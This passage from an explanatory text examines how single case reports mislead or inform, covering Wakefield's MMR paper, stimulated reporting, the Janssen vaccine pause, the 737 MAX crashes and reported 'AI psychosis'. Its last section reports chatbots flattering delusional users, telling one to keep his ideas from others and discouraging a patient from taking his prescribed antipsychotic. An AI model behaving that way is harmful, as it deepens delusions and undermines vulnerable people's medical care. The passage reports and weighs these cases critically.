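The twelve children came to Wakefield partly through an anti-vaccine campaign and contacts between parents. *How the case against the MMR vaccine was fixed* (Deer, 2011), a journalist's investigation in the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ), reports that a solicitor, Richard Barr, had hired Wakefield two years before Wakefield's paper was published to support a lawsuit against the vaccine's makers. Barr's newsletter asked clients and contacts to get in touch if their children had symptoms such as pain, weight loss or fever, so he could refer them to Wakefield. An anti-vaccine campaign sent him the mother of child 2, and the parents of children 9 and 10 were contacts of hers. Children 6 and 7 were brothers, and their mother gave Wakefield's name to the mother of child 12. Child 11 flew in from the United States.

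Families thus entered the series partly because they suspected the vaccine. Recruiting this way made a paper in which most parents blame MMR almost certain to appear whether or not MMR causes autism, so the paper's likelihood ratio was close to 1. Chatbot cases that reached researchers through plaintiffs' lawyers would have the same defect, even if every case were true.

The details were unreliable as well. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, obtained the children's records for a disciplinary hearing, and Deer compared them with the paper. Three of the nine children reported to have regressive autism had no autism diagnosis. The paper described all twelve children as "previously normal", but five had developmental problems on record before the injection. One was the boy with the apparent rechallenge, whose earlier notes mentioned developmental delay and restricted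 vocabulary. The discharge summary for child 11 put his first symptoms at 13 months, a month before his vaccination, but the paper put them a week after it.

Deer also found that 11 families had blamed the vaccine at the hospital, though the published paper reported eight. The three families left out of that count had reported intervals of months between vaccination and symptoms. Among all 11, the longest interval was four months. A draft circulated six months before publication reported nine families and a longest interval of 56 days. In the published paper, the longest interval was 14 days. Leaving out the slower cases created the close timing that readers found striking.

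Wakefield denies any wrongdoing and has said that his co-authors produced the data and he merely put it into tables and prose. Ten co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation in 2004. The GMC panel gave its findings on 28 January 2010, and five days later the editors of The Lancet (2010), in *Retraction*, withdrew the whole paper because its claims that the children were consecutively referred and that the investigations had ethical approval were false. These grounds were narrower than Deer's. In a BMJ editorial, *Wakefield's article linking MMR with autism was fraudulent*, Godlee, Smith and Marcovitch (2011) argued that incompetence could not explain the errors because they all pointed the same way.

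The GMC struck off both Wakefield and John Walker-Smith, the senior clinician. *Co-author of Wakefield paper on MMR vaccine wins his appeal* (Dyer, 2012) reports that Walker-Smith's 2012 appeal succeeded because the judge found the panel's reasoning about him superficial and in places wrong. The ruling did not vindicate the vaccine theory, which the judge said no respectable body of opinion supported.

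Even if the records had been accurate, the way the children were recruited would have made the series nearly worthless as evidence about MMR. The false details mattered because they hid signs, such as earlier developmental delays and gradual onset of symptoms, that would have led a careful reader to another explanation.

### How controlled studies removed the coincidence

To test the claim, researchers had to compare autistic children who had recently had the vaccine with children of the same age who had not. For *Autism and measles, mumps, and rubella vaccine* (1999), Taylor, Miller and colleagues searched registers and special schools in eight English health districts and found 498 autistic children born since 1979. They took the vaccination dates from computerised health records rather than from parents' memories.

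Their method includes only children who have autism. For each child, it compares the rate of onset in a set period after vaccination with the rate during the rest of the time the child was observed. Lasting differences between children, such as genes, cancel out, as they did in the rofecoxib study that compared patients with themselves. Age does not cancel out, and it was the main problem here, so the researchers adjusted for it. They could do this because some autistic children had the vaccine late or never, which let them see when symptoms appear without a recent injection.

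Wakefield and colleagues had suggested that if the vaccine was responsible, autism should have become more common after 1988. Taylor and colleagues found a steady rise by year of birth, with no jump or change in trend when MMR was introduced. One of their many comparisons did show a cluster of parents' first concerns within six months of vaccination, which they attributed to the difficulty of dating a gradual change. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, but it is plausible, because a parent asked for a date years later may well choose a round age such as 18 months. There was also no such cluster for regression, which was the subject of the 1998 paper.

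Critics then proposed that the harm might take longer to appear. Farrington, Miller and Taylor (2001), in *MMR and autism*, searched the same data for a raised risk at any time after vaccination. Of 357 autistic children, 64 had never had MMR, and 43 had received their only dose after the age of two, at a median age of 57 months. Most diagnoses came between the ages of 24 and 48 months, whether the children had received no dose, one or two.

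The Danish studies had far more children and did not use parents' recollections. Madsen and colleagues linked national registers for all 537,303 children born in Denmark from 1991 to 1998, of whom 82% had received MMR. Family doctors had reported each vaccination to be paid for it, before anyone knew which children would be autistic. A specialist checked 40 of the autism diagnoses against medical records and agreed with 37.

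The coincidence that misled parents also distorts the study's raw figures. Doctors diagnosed autistic disorder 263 times in 1.65 million vaccinated child-years (16 per 100,000) and 53 times in 482,000 unvaccinated child-years (11 per 100,000), so the raw rate was 45% higher after vaccination. But the study followed children from their first birthday, and they received the vaccine at 17 months on average. More than a third of the unvaccinated time therefore came from toddlers who were waiting for their injection and were too young for a diagnosis, which came at just over four years on average. After adjustment, mainly for age, the difference disappeared.

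Two decades after the Lancet paper, Hviid and colleagues (2019), in *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, repeated the analysis with 657,461 Danish children born from 1999 to 2010. The table gives the main results of all four studies. A relative risk of 1 means the vaccine makes no difference to the risk of autism.

| Study | Children with autism | Comparison | Relative risk (95% interval) |
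|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 498 | Regression within two months of MMR, against the same children's other months | 0.92 (0.38–2.21) |
| Farrington and colleagues | 357 | Diagnosis at any time after MMR, against unvaccinated time | 1.06 (0.49–2.30) |
| Madsen and colleagues | 316 | Autistic disorder in vaccinated and unvaccinated children | 0.92 (0.68–1.24) |
| Hviid and colleagues | 6,517 | Autism in vaccinated and unvaccinated children | 0.93 (0.85–1.02) |

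The English studies were too small to rule out a doubling of the risk, but they could rule out the much larger increase that the twelve cases implied. If two thirds of regressions had begun within two weeks of the injection, and the rest had been spread evenly over a year, the first figure in the table would have been above ten.

The Danish registers are a good test of whether the vaccine adds cases overall, but a poor test of whether it triggers symptoms within two weeks, because they record when a child was diagnosed rather than when symptoms began. Hviid and colleagues' upper limit of 1.02 allows for at most two or three extra diagnoses per 100,000 children a year.

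Parents who already have an autistic child might avoid the vaccine for their next one, which would make the vaccine look safer than it is. Hviid and colleagues adjusted for autistic siblings and other risk factors. They also tested the narrower theory that MMR harms only susceptible children, and found no consistent increase in autism in any subgroup, including children with an autistic sibling.

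Regression also occurred before the MMR vaccine. A study summarised in *Does Vaccination Increase the Risk of Autism Spectrum Disorder?* found it in 18.4% of autistic children from before the MMR era and 15.6% of those from after it.

### What the publicity did

The paper was hedged, but at the press conference Wakefield said he could no longer support giving the vaccine to children and called the matter a "moral issue", according to Science News' *Journal retracts flawed study linking MMR vaccine and autism*. British uptake had been above 90% in the mid-1990s. It fell to a low of 80% in 2003–4, according to Godlee and colleagues, and had recovered only slightly by January 2011. The World Health Organization recommends 95%, so at the low point four times as many children were missing the vaccine as the target allows. In 2008 health officials declared measles endemic in England and Wales for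 the first time in 14 years.

Nobody can say exactly how much of the fall in uptake came from this paper and the coverage of it. The judge in Walker-Smith's appeal called the effect of Wakefield's statement on uptake "predictable". Good studies did not quickly restore uptake. Taylor and colleagues published 16 months after the Lancet paper and Madsen and colleagues in 2002, yet uptake reached its lowest point after both. In September 2004, when another large British study found no link, London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *No link found between MMR and autism in large comprehensive MRC study* (2004) put uptake at under 82%.

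Publicity about a suspected harm also produces new cases, because it changes how people understand their own past. The mother of child 12 told the GMC panel that another mother had made her suspicious of MMR, and that she concluded it was to blame four years after her son's injection. "It was like a jigsaw puzzle", she said. Her son became a vaccine case without any change in his condition.

### Lawsuits and stimulated reporting

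In reporting systems, the same effect is called stimulated reporting. Suppose 1,000 cases of some illness follow the use of a product every year and people report 5% of them, so the regulator receives 50 reports. If a lawsuit then persuades people to report 20%, the regulator receives 200. Reports have increased fourfold, although the illness has not become more common.

Anyone can submit such reports to the United States' Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. Goodman and Nordin (2006), in *Vaccine adverse event reporting system reporting source*, used a word search of its public files to find reports connected with litigation, and traced many of the autism reports to lawsuits. According to the medical blog Respectful Insolence (2008), they also found that half of the system's reports of mental retardation in 2002 were related to litigation. Two thirds of the reports connecting vaccines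 with autism arrived after American paediatricians recommended removing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative that other vaccines contained but MMR did not.

A word search misses any report whose sender did not mention a lawyer, so the true share was probably higher. But a parent who has hired a lawyer may still be describing a real injury. Lawsuits also prompted reports of heart attacks in people taking rofecoxib, a drug that did cause them. A surge of reports after a lawsuit is therefore weak evidence either way. It is easier to interpret if we know who sent the reports and whether the events themselves became more frequent.

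### Most signals are never tested

The MMR paper is a famous failure, but few case reports are tested so many times. *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Loke, Price and colleagues, 2006) followed up the 63 case reports of suspected new drug reactions that five medical journals published in 1997. Almost six years later, 52 of them (83%) had not been evaluated in detail, and controlled studies supported only three.

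Only 11 of the 63 suspicions had received a detailed evaluation, so the 60 that were not confirmed cannot all be counted as false alarms. Of those 11, 3 were confirmed, or 27%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 61%. The other 52 might do worse, since researchers presumably chose the more plausible or more serious suspicions to examine.

*Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Venning, 1982), the older review that Vandenbroucke cites, found that 35 of 47 anecdotes (74%) were clearly correct. Venning followed up first reports published in four leading journals in 1963. He waited 18 years, and 14 of his 47 anecdotes concerned kinds of reaction in which false alarms are unlikely. Loke and colleagues waited six years and counted a report as supported only if a controlled study backed it. Much of the gap between Venning's 74% and their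 5% probably comes from these choices, not from doctors having become worse observers.

Computers have since made it much easier to generate suspicions. Researchers can search a database of reports in seconds for drugs that people mention unusually often alongside a particular illness. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) collected 56 new signals of this kind, involving 24 drugs. Other papers had cited the studies that reported these signals a median of seven times, but Loke and his colleagues found no study that confirmed any of the 56. For a few, they found evidence against the link. For instance, one analysis had linked two antiviral drugs to miscarriage, but a later cohort study found no association with poor birth outcomes. For most, they found no follow-up study at all, which is usually what "unconfirmed" means in these surveys.

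Defenders of case reports can answer that these reports are only meant to raise suspicions. Jeffrey Aronson, a co-author of the 2006 survey, makes a version of this point with Hauben, noting that many drug reactions first come to light as anecdotes, which then usually need formal studies to verify them. On this view, the survey is a criticism of the researchers who should have followed up, and a case report isn't flawed just because it is unconfirmed.

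That is true, but someone has to check the suspicions, and the surveys show that usually nobody does. The ones that do get checked aren't necessarily the most likely to be true. MMR and autism got several large studies because the scare was frightening parents, while most of the 56 drug signals got none.

In the meantime, doctors still have to decide whether to keep using the product. Walker-Smith co-authored the paper on the twelve cases with Wakefield, but Solicitors Journal's *GMC swallows bitter pill of High Court ruling* reports that he wrote to Wakefield that he supported the government's policy on MMR until there was more evidence.

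## Blood clots after the Janssen vaccine and the first Boeing 737 MAX crash: regulators acting on few cases

Regulators often have to decide whether to let people keep using a product before anyone has tested a suspected harm in a controlled study. On 13 April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's Janssen COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of a rare blood clot. In late 2018, the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after a crash that killed 189 people. A second MAX crashed less than five months after the first.

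### How many clots to expect

By 12 April, Americans had received 6.86 million doses of the Janssen vaccine. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, the same voluntary system that collected the autism reports driven by lawsuits, had six reports of clots in the veins that drain the brain. The patients were women aged 18 to 48 whose symptoms began 6 to 13 days after the injection. All six needed intensive care, and one died.

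The day after the pause began, a CDC vaccine-safety official compared these cases with the number expected by chance. *Reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after Janssen COVID-19 vaccine* (Shimabukuro, 2021), the official's slides, calculates that number by multiplying the people exposed by the base rate and the time window. About 1.4 million of the doses had gone to women aged 20 to 50. Vaccination had started 41 days earlier, so the time these women had had to develop a clot ranged from almost none to 41 days. Shimabukuro used the average, 20.5 days, or 5.6% of a year. Estimates of the base rate ranged from 0.5 to 2 cases per 100,000 people a year. The lowest estimate gives 1,402,712 × 0.000005 × 0.056, or 0.39 expected cases.

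The last column of the table adds the chance of six or more cases under the Poisson model.

| Base rate per 100,000 a year | Expected cases | Observed ÷ expected | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 15.2 | about 1 in 300,000 |
| 1.0 | 0.79 | 7.6 | about 1 in 6,000 |
| 1.5 | 1.18 | 5.1 | about 1 in 700 |
| 2.0 | 1.58 | 3.8 | about 1 in 180 |

This comparison overstates the evidence for a link because Shimabukuro chose women aged 20 to 50 after seeing who had fallen ill, which can make a coincidence look striking. The same calculation for all 6.86 million doses gives between 1.9 and 7.7 expected cases, and six is unremarkable at the upper end. But there was an independent reason to focus on younger women. European regulators had already found similar clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine, mostly in women under 60 and within two weeks of the first dose, as Oliver (2021) notes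 in a later CDC review.

The base rates were also averages for the whole population, but women get this clot three times as often as men. Adjusting for sex alone would raise the highest expected number from 1.6 to about 2.4, and the chance of six or more cases to about 1 in 30. Adjusting for the patients' ages would raise both further, since half of all people who get the clot are under 37. If clots had been the only unusual finding in these women, a sceptic could reasonably have asked for more data.

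### Why the low platelets mattered

All six women were also short of platelets, the blood cells that clump together to stop bleeding. A severe shortage normally causes bleeding, so it rarely occurs together with clots in the brain. Four of the six had counts of 18,000 or below, when the normal minimum is 150,000.

Shimabukuro had no base rate for the combination, but could compare Janssen's vaccine with the others. After 182.6 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which use messenger RNA (mRNA), the system held three reports of the brain clot, all in people with normal platelets. If the combination had followed those vaccines as often as it followed Janssen's, there would have been about 160 reports of it. If the six cases had been coincidences spread at random among all the doses, the chance of all six following a Janssen dose would have been about 1 in 440 million. Many mRNA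 recipients were older, many had received two doses, and the European news had made American doctors more alert to clots after vaccines of Janssen's type, but these differences don't plausibly explain why there were no reports instead of about 160.

The three mRNA reports are also a sign of under-reporting. Even at the lowest base rate, and over the same average window, about 50 people should have had a brain clot by chance after that many doses. The expected numbers in the table count every case, while the observed number counts only reported cases, so the ratios probably understate the true excess after the Janssen vaccine.

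Laboratory tests suggested a mechanism. Five of the six women were tested for antibodies against platelet factor 4, a protein that platelets release, and all five tested positive. A known reaction to heparin, a common anti-clotting drug, involves the same antibodies and also causes clots and low platelets together. The Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines both use a modified adenovirus, a type of common cold virus, as a carrier.

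### The pause and the search for more cases

CDC and FDA (2021) called the cases "extremely rare" and recommended pausing use of the vaccine "out of an abundance of caution". They also wanted the pause to alert hospitals that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients. Four of the six had received it.

To find other cases, FDA doctors read new reports daily and CDC searched the database for clots in large vessels. Both requested medical records to confirm the low platelets. They left out common events such as heart attacks and ordinary leg clots, because coincidental cases would have outnumbered any caused by the vaccine. They also excluded a woman who had COVID-19 at the time, because the infection could have explained her clots. Shimabukuro's *Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS) following Janssen COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) reports 15 confirmed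 cases, three of them fatal, in 7.98 million doses as of 21 April. The rate was 7.0 per million doses in women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 in older women. No case had been confirmed among men, who had received about 4 million doses, although one man had developed the condition in a clinical trial before the vaccine was authorised.

Women in their thirties had the highest rate, 11.8 per million. That figure was based on seven cases, which are compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 24 per million, so it could not show that they were at greater risk than women in their twenties or forties.

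The overall rate had risen from 0.87 to 1.9 per million in nine days. Some women vaccinated just before the pause had since fallen ill, and the new count included clots outside the brain. Publicity had also prompted doctors to report cases, a effect known as stimulated reporting, but unlike the autism reports, each case had to be confirmed against medical records. All six patients known to have received heparin had entered hospital before CDC alerted doctors.

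The count rose to 54 cases by the end of August, or 3.83 per million doses, according to Oliver. *Activation of coagulation and proinflammatory pathways in thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* reports 60 cases in more than 17 million people by June 2022, or 3.53 per million. The first six reports had therefore understated the risk about fourfold. The 95% range around six cases, 0.3 to 1.9 per million, doesn't include either later rate because the range allows for chance but not for unreported cases.

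CDC also had a system of linked health records that doesn't depend on anyone suspecting the vaccine. It found no brain clots among 142,122 Janssen recipients, but that sample was too small to help, because by the rule of three, zero cases is compatible with a rate of up to 21 per million.

### Weighing clots against COVID-19

On 23 April the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the outside experts who advise CDC, voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021) describe the estimate behind the vote in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*. If vaccination resumed at half its earlier pace for six months, about 9.8 million people would receive the vaccine. That would prevent 586 to 1,435 deaths from COVID-19 and cause an expected 26 cases of the clotting syndrome. Limiting the vaccine to people aged 50 and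 over would reduce the expected cases to two but prevent only 54 to 257 deaths.

The benefits and risks were closest for younger women. Per million doses given to women aged 18 to 49, the vaccine would prevent 297 hospital admissions and six deaths from COVID-19, and cause about seven cases of the syndrome. Three of the first 15 patients had died, so seven cases would mean one or two deaths. But this estimate compared the Janssen vaccine with no vaccine over a single month. A woman who could get the Pfizer vaccine that same week would take on the clotting risk for almost no benefit if she chose Janssen. The four members who voted no wanted stronger language about the risk to women under 50. The FDA added a warning about rare clots, and vaccination resumed.

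In December 2021 the committee compared the Janssen vaccine with the alternatives and recommended the mRNA vaccines over it. In May 2022 the FDA restricted the Janssen vaccine to adults who could not get, or would not take, another one. Oliver's December review listed nine deaths. Its estimated rate for women in their thirties, 10.6 per million doses, was only slightly below the April figure, but Americans could get other vaccines more easily than they could in April.

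MacNeil and colleagues' figures can also be used to argue against the pause. Before it began, about 1.1 million people received the vaccine every ten days. If those doses had been permanently lost, the model's rates imply 60 to 160 more COVID-19 deaths and about three fewer cases of the syndrome. The pause was defensible only because most people could get a different vaccine or wait ten days, and because the agencies used the time to learn who was at risk and to tell doctors how to treat the syndrome.

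### Did the pause damage trust?

A large survey doesn't clearly support critics' fear that stopping the Janssen vaccine would frighten people away from all vaccines. CMU Delphi's *Vaccine Hesitancy and the J&J Vaccine Suspension* (2021) found that the share of unvaccinated respondents who gave side effects as a reason for hesitating rose from 22% to 29% after the announcement. The share who said they didn't need a vaccine also rose, from 16% to 20%, which blood clots can't explain. Willing people were getting vaccinated every day and leaving the group, so those who remained were more reluctant in general.

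The COVID States Project avoided this problem by interviewing the same people before and after the pause. Its report, *Assessing the Impact of the Pause in Johnson & Johnson Vaccine Use*, found a small fall in hesitancy, largely because some people who had been hesitant in early April were vaccinated by the end of the month.

Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, tracked 56,193 unvaccinated Americans. The hesitant share rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the Janssen pause and 0.4 a day during it, then levelled off. But when the researchers described the pause to unvaccinated people, 43% said it made them less willing to take an mRNA vaccine, including 64% of those who distrusted CDC and 22% of those who trusted it. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, and many of those who distrusted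 CDC would probably have refused anyway.

The largest estimate of harm comes from an undergraduate thesis, Kohler's *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (2022), which modelled how vaccination would have continued without the pause. It concluded that the pause left 11 million fewer Americans vaccinated by mid-June and led to up to 500 additional deaths from COVID-19. These figures depend on a guess about when demand would have slowed by itself. Over half of adults had already had a dose, and PLOS Blogs' *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*, which reviews 12 studies, argues that the country was reaching a plateau at about that time anyway.

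Europe offers a better comparison because some countries paused AstraZeneca's vaccine in March 2021 and others did not. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) found that first-dose uptake fell by 0.52 percentage points in 19 countries that paused, relative to nine that didn't, with a p-value of 0.86. A p-value that high for so small a difference implies a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The study could therefore have missed an effect the size of Kohler's 11 million people, who are only about 4% of American adults, although people have cited it as evidence of no effect.

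Rader, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Persistent drop in confidence following US recommended pause of Ad26.COV2.S vaccine administration*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from another large survey, and confidence in the Janssen vaccine itself clearly suffered. Taking all the evidence together, the pause probably deepened the distrust of some people who already distrusted the authorities, and had a modest effect, if any, on vaccination overall. The evidence does not support the confident predictions of disaster that critics made at the time.

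### One crash and a known mechanism

The first 737 MAX to crash was a Lion Air flight that fell into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. The flight recorder showed that a faulty sensor had indicated the aircraft's nose was too high. Software called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, responded by pushing the nose down, and did so again each time the pilots pulled up. Every 737 MAX had the same software. Within weeks, investigators had established from this one accident that such a failure could happen and that it had caused the crash, without needing to ask how many such crashes chance would produce.

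The accident could not show how often such a crash would happen again. The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November telling crews how to respond to the malfunction, then estimated the remaining risk with its standard method for airliners. FlightGlobal reports that, by the agency's estimate, leaving the software unchanged could lead to 15 fatal crashes before the last of the fleet retired. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the rate as one crash every two or three years. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software.

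Peter DeFazio, who chaired the congressional committee that released the analysis in December 2019, accused the FAA of having "rolled the dice". The figure of 15 was for a fleet that would never be repaired, but the FAA intended to have the software replaced. According to Aerospace America, Steve Dickson, who became head of the agency after both crashes, told the committee that the FAA had believed the emergency directive was sufficient until then. The decision should be judged on whether the agency had good grounds for that belief.

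The FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within 10 seconds, amid what AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) describes as a "cacophony" of alarms. If the projection used that assumption, as it appears to have done, then 15 crashes imply about 1,500 malfunctions over the fleet's life. If 10 in every 100 crews failed, the same number of malfunctions would cause 150 crashes. The projection therefore depended heavily on a success rate that no one had measured in ordinary pilots.

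The evidence already available was against the assumption that nearly all crews could handle the malfunction. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely, so two crews had faced it and one had failed. If 99% of crews could handle it, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts would be 2%. Neither crew had the directive, which was supposed to enable crews to cope, but Boeing already had a warning that it might not be enough. The House Transportation Committee's final report describes a simulator test, years before the crash, in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

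On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same software pushed its nose down. The two accidents killed 346 people. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA grounded the aircraft only after the second. The Ethiopian pilots had cut the power to the motors that tilt the tail, as the directive instructed, but at their speed they could not turn the tail back by hand. They restored the power, and the software pushed the nose down again. The FAA had thus been wrong about how quickly crews would react, and wrong to assume that the prescribed response would save an aircraft once they had begun it.

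If the estimate of one crash every two or three years had been right, the chance of another within about three months of the analysis would have been roughly 10%. It should have been even lower, because only a few hundred of the thousands of aircraft that Boeing planned were in service. The second crash was therefore evidence that the estimate was too low. In 2022 a National Academies of Sciences panel recommended 13 changes to the FAA's risk-assessment process, though the agency declined to discuss the 737 MAX analysis with the panel.

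### Two decisions compared

| | Janssen vaccine, April 2021 | 737 MAX, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Six patients, one dead; later about 4 cases per million doses | 189 dead in one event, with every occupant of the next aircraft at risk |
| Evidence of mechanism | Antibodies and resemblance to a known drug reaction | Flight-recorder data and the software's own design |
| Cost of stopping while waiting for evidence | More COVID-19 infections, limited by two other vaccines | Cancelled flights and large financial losses |
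| Reversibility | Vaccination could resume within days | A grounding could be lifted, but a crash could not be undone |

The case for stopping was stronger for the aircraft than for the vaccine. The mechanism behind the crash was better established, and grounding the aircraft would have cost money, whereas pausing a vaccine in a pandemic could lead to deaths. Yet the health agencies paused the vaccine before calculating the risks, while the FAA calculated the risks and let the aircraft keep flying. This may be partly because the FAA had an interim remedy that looked adequate on paper. The CDC and the FDA could protect women awaiting the vaccine only by pausing it or warning those at risk, and on 13 April they didn't yet know whom to warn.

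Regulators have good reason to act on weak evidence of a deadly risk when they can reverse the action, but a pause can do harm while it lasts. South Africa also suspended the Janssen vaccine for two weeks, as a third wave of infections was beginning, and had no other vaccine to give its health workers. The same six American cases were a weaker reason to pause there than in the United States, because delaying vaccination was more harmful.

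Whether a pause is worthwhile also depends on what people can find out during it. The ten-day American pause in Janssen vaccinations was long enough to establish roughly who else had the syndrome, how often it occurred and whether doctors knew the treatment. In December 2018, the FAA needed to know whether ordinary airline crews could recover from the fault by following the directive. It could have grounded the aircraft for a few weeks, tested crews in simulators and counted how many recovered.

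## "AI psychosis": from single patients to health records

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually through delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations. In 2025 newspapers began to report on people whose delusions had grown during long conversations with chatbots, and this became popularly known as "AI psychosis". No such diagnosis exists, and *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) uses the phrase only as a descriptive label. The suspected harm is more like the heart attacks after Vioxx than the clots after the Janssen vaccine, because psychosis is fairly common, has many causes and leaves no antibody to test for. But a chatbot, unlike a drug, leaves a word-for-word record of the exposure, which doctors can read if they obtain it.

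### A warning before the first cases

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark, suggested in a 2023 editorial that chatbots might set off psychosis in people already prone to it. Reports of such patients became common about two years later. PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis* summarises his argument that the trigger might be the "cognitive dissonance" of talking to something that seems alive when the user knows it is a machine. In one of his invented examples of what doctors might see, a user stays up all night with a chatbot, develops a hypothesis for cutting carbon that they believe will save the planet, and emails it to Al Gore.

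A prediction deserves some credit because nobody can have fitted it to a coincidence afterwards. A prediction also affects which cases come to light. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots and risk of delusions*, Østergaard has since heard from numerous chatbot users and, especially, their relatives. They wrote to him because they already suspected a chatbot, much as families went to Wakefield because they suspected a vaccine. Østergaard asked psychiatrists to start by writing up cases from their own clinics, where someone could at least check the patient's history.

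### What doctors could document

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit disorder, but no earlier psychosis. After 36 hours without sleep on call, she began using GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years before, and she asked whether he had left an AI version of himself. She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about him. The chatbot cautioned that it could never replace him, but it also described "digital resurrection tools" and told her: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could talk to her brother.

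Her delusions cleared with an antipsychotic drug, and she went home after seven days. Three months later, after she had gone back to long conversations with ChatGPT, the delusions returned. This resembles a positive rechallenge, but other things had changed since her discharge. Her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted both her antidepressant and her stimulant, and she had lost sleep while travelling. ChatGPT was also running a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues thought the second episode arose largely without its encouragement. After reading her chat logs, they concluded that the chatbot had helped to form the delusions of the first episode. The logs support that conclusion but can't show whether she would have become psychotic anyway. She had lost sleep before the first conversation, so she may already have been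 falling ill when she asked her question.

Another much-cited patient, a 60-year-old man, came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months because he wanted to remove chloride from his diet. Too much bromide causes paranoia and hallucinations, and his blood contained 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the normal maximum. He also had several vitamin deficiencies from a very restrictive diet, but his bromide level and his recovery over three weeks of treatment leave little doubt that bromide was the main cause of his symptoms.

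The chatbot's role is much less certain. The man reported reading on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, and his doctors thought the answer had probably concerned other purposes, such as cleaning. They never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and no specific health warning, so a chatbot can give such an answer. It is unknown whether ChatGPT gave him that answer, or whether he would otherwise have found the idea elsewhere. His case is one of poisoning through bad advice, so it adds nothing to the evidence that conversation feeds delusions, although reviews often list it beside cases that do provide such evidence.

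Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, quoted from a complete transcript of one long discussion with ChatGPT. Their patient, a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history, had taken about 10 g of dried psilocybin mushrooms as well as liquid psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, then slept about five hours in six nights. He came to believe that the drugs had perfected his brain. ChatGPT gave some sensible advice, such as not to leave his job unplanned, but mostly flattered him. When he asked what mania was, the reply included "You're not broken. You're expanding". Shah and Morrin considered the drugs the more likely cause and called any contribution from the chatbot "speculative".

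The transcript does support the narrower claim that the chatbot interfered with the man's treatment. The chatbot discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that the emergency doctors had prescribed, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused it. Psychotic patients often refuse medication without a chatbot's influence, but his stated reason suggests that the advice contributed here. Interference with treatment is probably the easiest kind of harm to trace to a chatbot in a single patient, because it happens quickly and concerns one specific decision.

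Drug use and previous illness cannot explain every case. One Danish student in his twenties had never been mentally ill, and neither had his relatives. While finishing his master's thesis, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and that he could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. The replies encouraged him and urged him to keep his ideas from people who did not understand. He used no drugs, and his smartwatch showed that he slept about eight hours a night. Both his parents had recently been diagnosed with serious illnesses, but many students go through such strain without a manic episode.

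This is about as clear a case as anyone is likely to find, and his psychiatrist, who later read the full log, shares his conviction that the chatbot contributed to the illness. But everyone who develops mania has a first episode, so his lack of earlier illness is weaker evidence than it sounds. The case also came to light because a journalist was looking for one. Six months after leaving hospital, the man read a newspaper article about chatbots and delusions in other countries and contacted its author. Like the families in Wakefield's study, he reinterpreted the past after hearing a theory, but his log was written before he heard it. He had mentioned ChatGPT to the emergency doctors, who didn't pursue it, so his hospital could easily have missed the connection.

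Later events can also change how a case looks. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who developed mania and hallucinations after three months and thousands of messages with a chatbot whose replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had total insomnia, a probable viral illness, a liking for energy drinks and a family history of mood disorder. About two months later she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. The chatbot may have brought on the illness earlier or made the first episode worse, but it is hard to attribute a lasting condition that runs in families to a chatbot.

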